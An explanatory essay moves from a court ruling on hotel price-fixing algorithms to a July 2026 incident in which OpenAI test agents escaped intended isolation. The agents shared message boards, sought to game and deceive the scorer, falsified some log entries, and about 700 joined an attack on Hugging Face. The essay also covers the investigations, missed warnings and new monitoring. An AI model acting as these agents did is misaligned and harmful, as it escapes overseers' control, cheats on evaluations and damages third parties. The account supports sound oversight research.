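The Third Circuit agreed that using the same software is not in itself illegal, but held that the guests had alleged more than that. The software allegedly collected confidential data from competing hotels and used them to advise each hotel, which a spreadsheet doesn't do. On the timing, the court replied that the alleged conspiracy consisted of how the hotels used the software from 2018 onwards, not of their decisions to adopt it. On the hotels' final say, it replied that an agreement to fix prices is still an agreement if its members sometimes depart from it.

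Law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees courts moving toward allowing algorithmic price-fixing claims to proceed if plaintiffs allege that the software pooled competitors' sensitive, nonpublic data. On that reading, the two appeals courts reached different results mainly because the guests made different allegations. But Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, think the second decision may lead to Supreme Court review.

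Data pooling is easier to prove than a shared intention because it leaves records of which data went where. However, whether buyers are harmed doesn't always depend on pooling. A rule against pooling would ban software that used pooled data only to warn hotels about weak demand, even though those warnings might lead hotels to cut prices. It would also allow algorithms that see only public prices, though they might still learn to keep prices high.

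At this stage of the Atlantic City case, the court had to assume that the guests' factual claims were true, so its decision did not settle how Cendyn's software works or whether the hotels broke the law. It held that the lower court had been wrong to expect the guests to explain how a private program works before they could demand the company's records. With access to the software, an expert could run it with and without the competitors' data and see whether the recommended rates changed.

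## The July 2026 incident in which supposedly isolated agents shared a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents that it intended to keep isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could read what the agents had written to one another, so they learned far more than the hotel guests, who could only allege what passed through Cendyn's software.

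Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research, examines the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI's technical report covers a longer period and describes what the company's staff noticed and when.

### What the designers assumed

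In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to obtain a secret code, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each in a separate computing environment. But they all fetched software from the same internal store, where users' activity was visible to one another. The agents could therefore notice one another before any of them tried to communicate.

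| Subject | What OpenAI meant an agent to see | What agents on the board saw |
|---|---|---|
| Other agents | Nothing | Traces of their activity, then their messages |
| Other agents' findings | Nothing | Notes, files and tools posted for anyone to use |
| The scoring process | The rules in its instructions | Those rules, a published paper about the test and other agents' guesses |

The board worked much like a public signal among the agents that found it, since each could read the messages and see others replying. Most agents never found it. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, for example, about 6% of them took part.

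The agents that joined the board mostly had tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI reports that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to join.

### How information and roles spread

The agent that started the main board had concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

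OpenAI replaced the software store on July 6, which erased an earlier board of messages that agents had left there, but agents were communicating again two days later. They wrote in abbreviated English, so they had no private code to relearn. OpenAI had also trained the research model while earlier boards existed, so the model may have retained the habit of looking for one.

About ten hours after the main board appeared, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and the newcomer began to organize the others. It sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) calls this an emergent hierarchy but adds that the evidence shows temporary delegation, not enforceable command.

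The agents also developed rules for shared work, such as announcing a plan and waiting for a veto. This worked when one agent wanted to restore a missing file that another agent managed. It posted a countdown, received no objection and went ahead, and the other agent later thanked it. A different agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto. The lack of objections was almost no evidence of consent, because the others may not have had time to read the proposal.

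Not all conventions spread by copying, and some arose more than once. For example, two agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently. The first mailbox never received a message, but the second came into use, and similar ones soon followed. An overseer who saw two agents using the same convention therefore couldn't conclude that one had learned it from the other.

Anyone could post under any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically, so readers could check that the same agent had written them. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

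### A shared mistake about the scorer

Within four hours, the agents had a way to work out the correct flag for any task without doing the task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting that flag.

The agents held back because they believed the scorer would also read their records and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in an unintended way. This belief came from the published paper about the test, but OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Much of the agents' work over the following days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to understand or deceive the supposed check.

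Sharing information did not correct the mistake. The agents relied on the same paper, so their agreement was not independent evidence. An agent also couldn't test the belief itself, because its run ended when it submitted an answer. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after their own runs ended, which let the group observe something no single agent could. In the cases the investigators traced, this revealed only a little about how the scorer ran.

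Simon argues that we should judge separately whether such a group coordinates well, whether its beliefs are accurate and whether it stays within its authorized task. These agents coordinated reasonably well but did badly on accuracy and on staying within their task. Even their coordination may have been worse than it looks, because during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, they never found a general way to get past the scorer they imagined.

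### Why agents joined the attack

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the peak. The classifiers labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. They labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

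OpenAI's report instead describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked, partly because many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Their analysis is more detailed, but they did not check the classifications closely, and an agent might want old records for either purpose. Protecting the answers better would do little to stop agents that want to know how they will be judged.

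Some agents took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. Many of them believed that seeing a flag too early had already disqualified them, so their participation may not show a willingness to sacrifice their scores for the group. One reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". Another agent abandoned a risky experiment to protect its submission. The evidence for cooperation is therefore stronger in cases where helping put little of an agent's own score at risk.

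OpenAI suggests that the cooperation came from training. It trains models to work together through an official tool, and believes that they extended this behavior to channels it had not provided. That is plausible, but the independent investigation did not examine how the behavior arose in training.

The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and a few held back. One recognized another agent's activity as malicious and decided to avoid it entirely.

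### What OpenAI could see at the time

OpenAI's staff saw parts of the problem well before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team observed an agent using an earlier message board |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to agents using a board during an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
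| July 5–7 | After an outage, responders found that agents had compromised the software store, replaced it and let cyber tests resume |
| July 8–13 | Agents built new boards and attacked Hugging Face without OpenAI detecting it |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on July 16 |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some could have triggered an earlier response. It says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had linked a board to the test the week before, so there was an information asymmetry within OpenAI. The public learned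 of the board on August 5, when OpenAI described it in a presentation, Fortune (2026) reports.

The agents hid very little in their reasoning. When one found the board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" Auditing that agent's reasoning alone would have exposed the channel, whereas auditing one bidder's prices can miss collusion completely. Determining which agents had influenced which others still required auditing them jointly.

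### What the investigators reconstructed

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They also checked a random sample of messages and estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A small part of the communication took place elsewhere.

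OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts for signs of the intrusion, so that set could not be used to estimate what share of agents had stayed out of the attack. OpenAI later provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen because the agents had used the board. These allowed a fairer estimate of that share among agents on the board, but not among the many that never found it.

OpenAI also set the dates and questions for the investigation and could redact non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their report notes it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledge making some decisions about the text to keep companies willing to invite outside investigators.

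The investigators' greatest difficulty was the amount of text, so they relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, so their summaries may exaggerate how well the group coordinated or understate how deceptive it was. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident they would have noticed any.

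The two reports also seem to conflict on tampering. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all apparently small tests, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. Both could be right if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither report establishes whether they do. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

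### Changes to monitoring

Before the incident, OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on its internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says it has extended this monitoring to training and testing of its most advanced models, and plans to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. It expects the teams it alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It also plans to make unauthorized coordination between agents a trigger for escalation.

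According to OpenAI, the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the attack reached Hugging Face. This seems likely, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI already knew what to look for, and its report doesn't include the system's false alarm rate. The agents were also trying to deceive an automated scorer that they thought would ignore their reasoning. Agents that expect someone to read their reasoning might write less openly.

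### A forum in the open, and the question of frequency

Agents can also share a board without coordinating much. Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit, opened in late January 2026. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) describes how agents post there in public while people mostly watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the forum soon had more than two million registered agents.

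*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) examined an archive of the forum and found that coordination had severe drawbacks when agents tried to solve tasks without central direction. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites an unreviewed preprint by Yee and Sharma that reports a 6.7% success rate on cooperative tasks. *MoltNet* (2026) cites a study by Li that traced many of the forum's viral episodes to people, so some of the activity that looked collective did not start with agents.

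Moltbook's agents had no common task, while those on OpenAI's board faced the same test and mostly ran on the same model. This suggests that a visible channel is not enough for close coordination, although the agents differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison. An overseer can take little reassurance from a low success rate, since the agents on OpenAI's board also failed to reach their main goal but still broke into another company's systems.

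The July incident shows that agents can create a shared channel even when their developer means to isolate them, but not how often this happens. Simon describes a second case, beginning in May, in which OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a disused programming wiki. The two cases are not independent, because the agents came from the same developer. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports of improvised boards among other companies' agents.

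OpenAI reviewed one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The run may not be typical, because it contributed to the model behind the attack.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehavior systematically. To estimate how often agents create such channels, companies would also have to count the runs in which agents could have created one but didn't.
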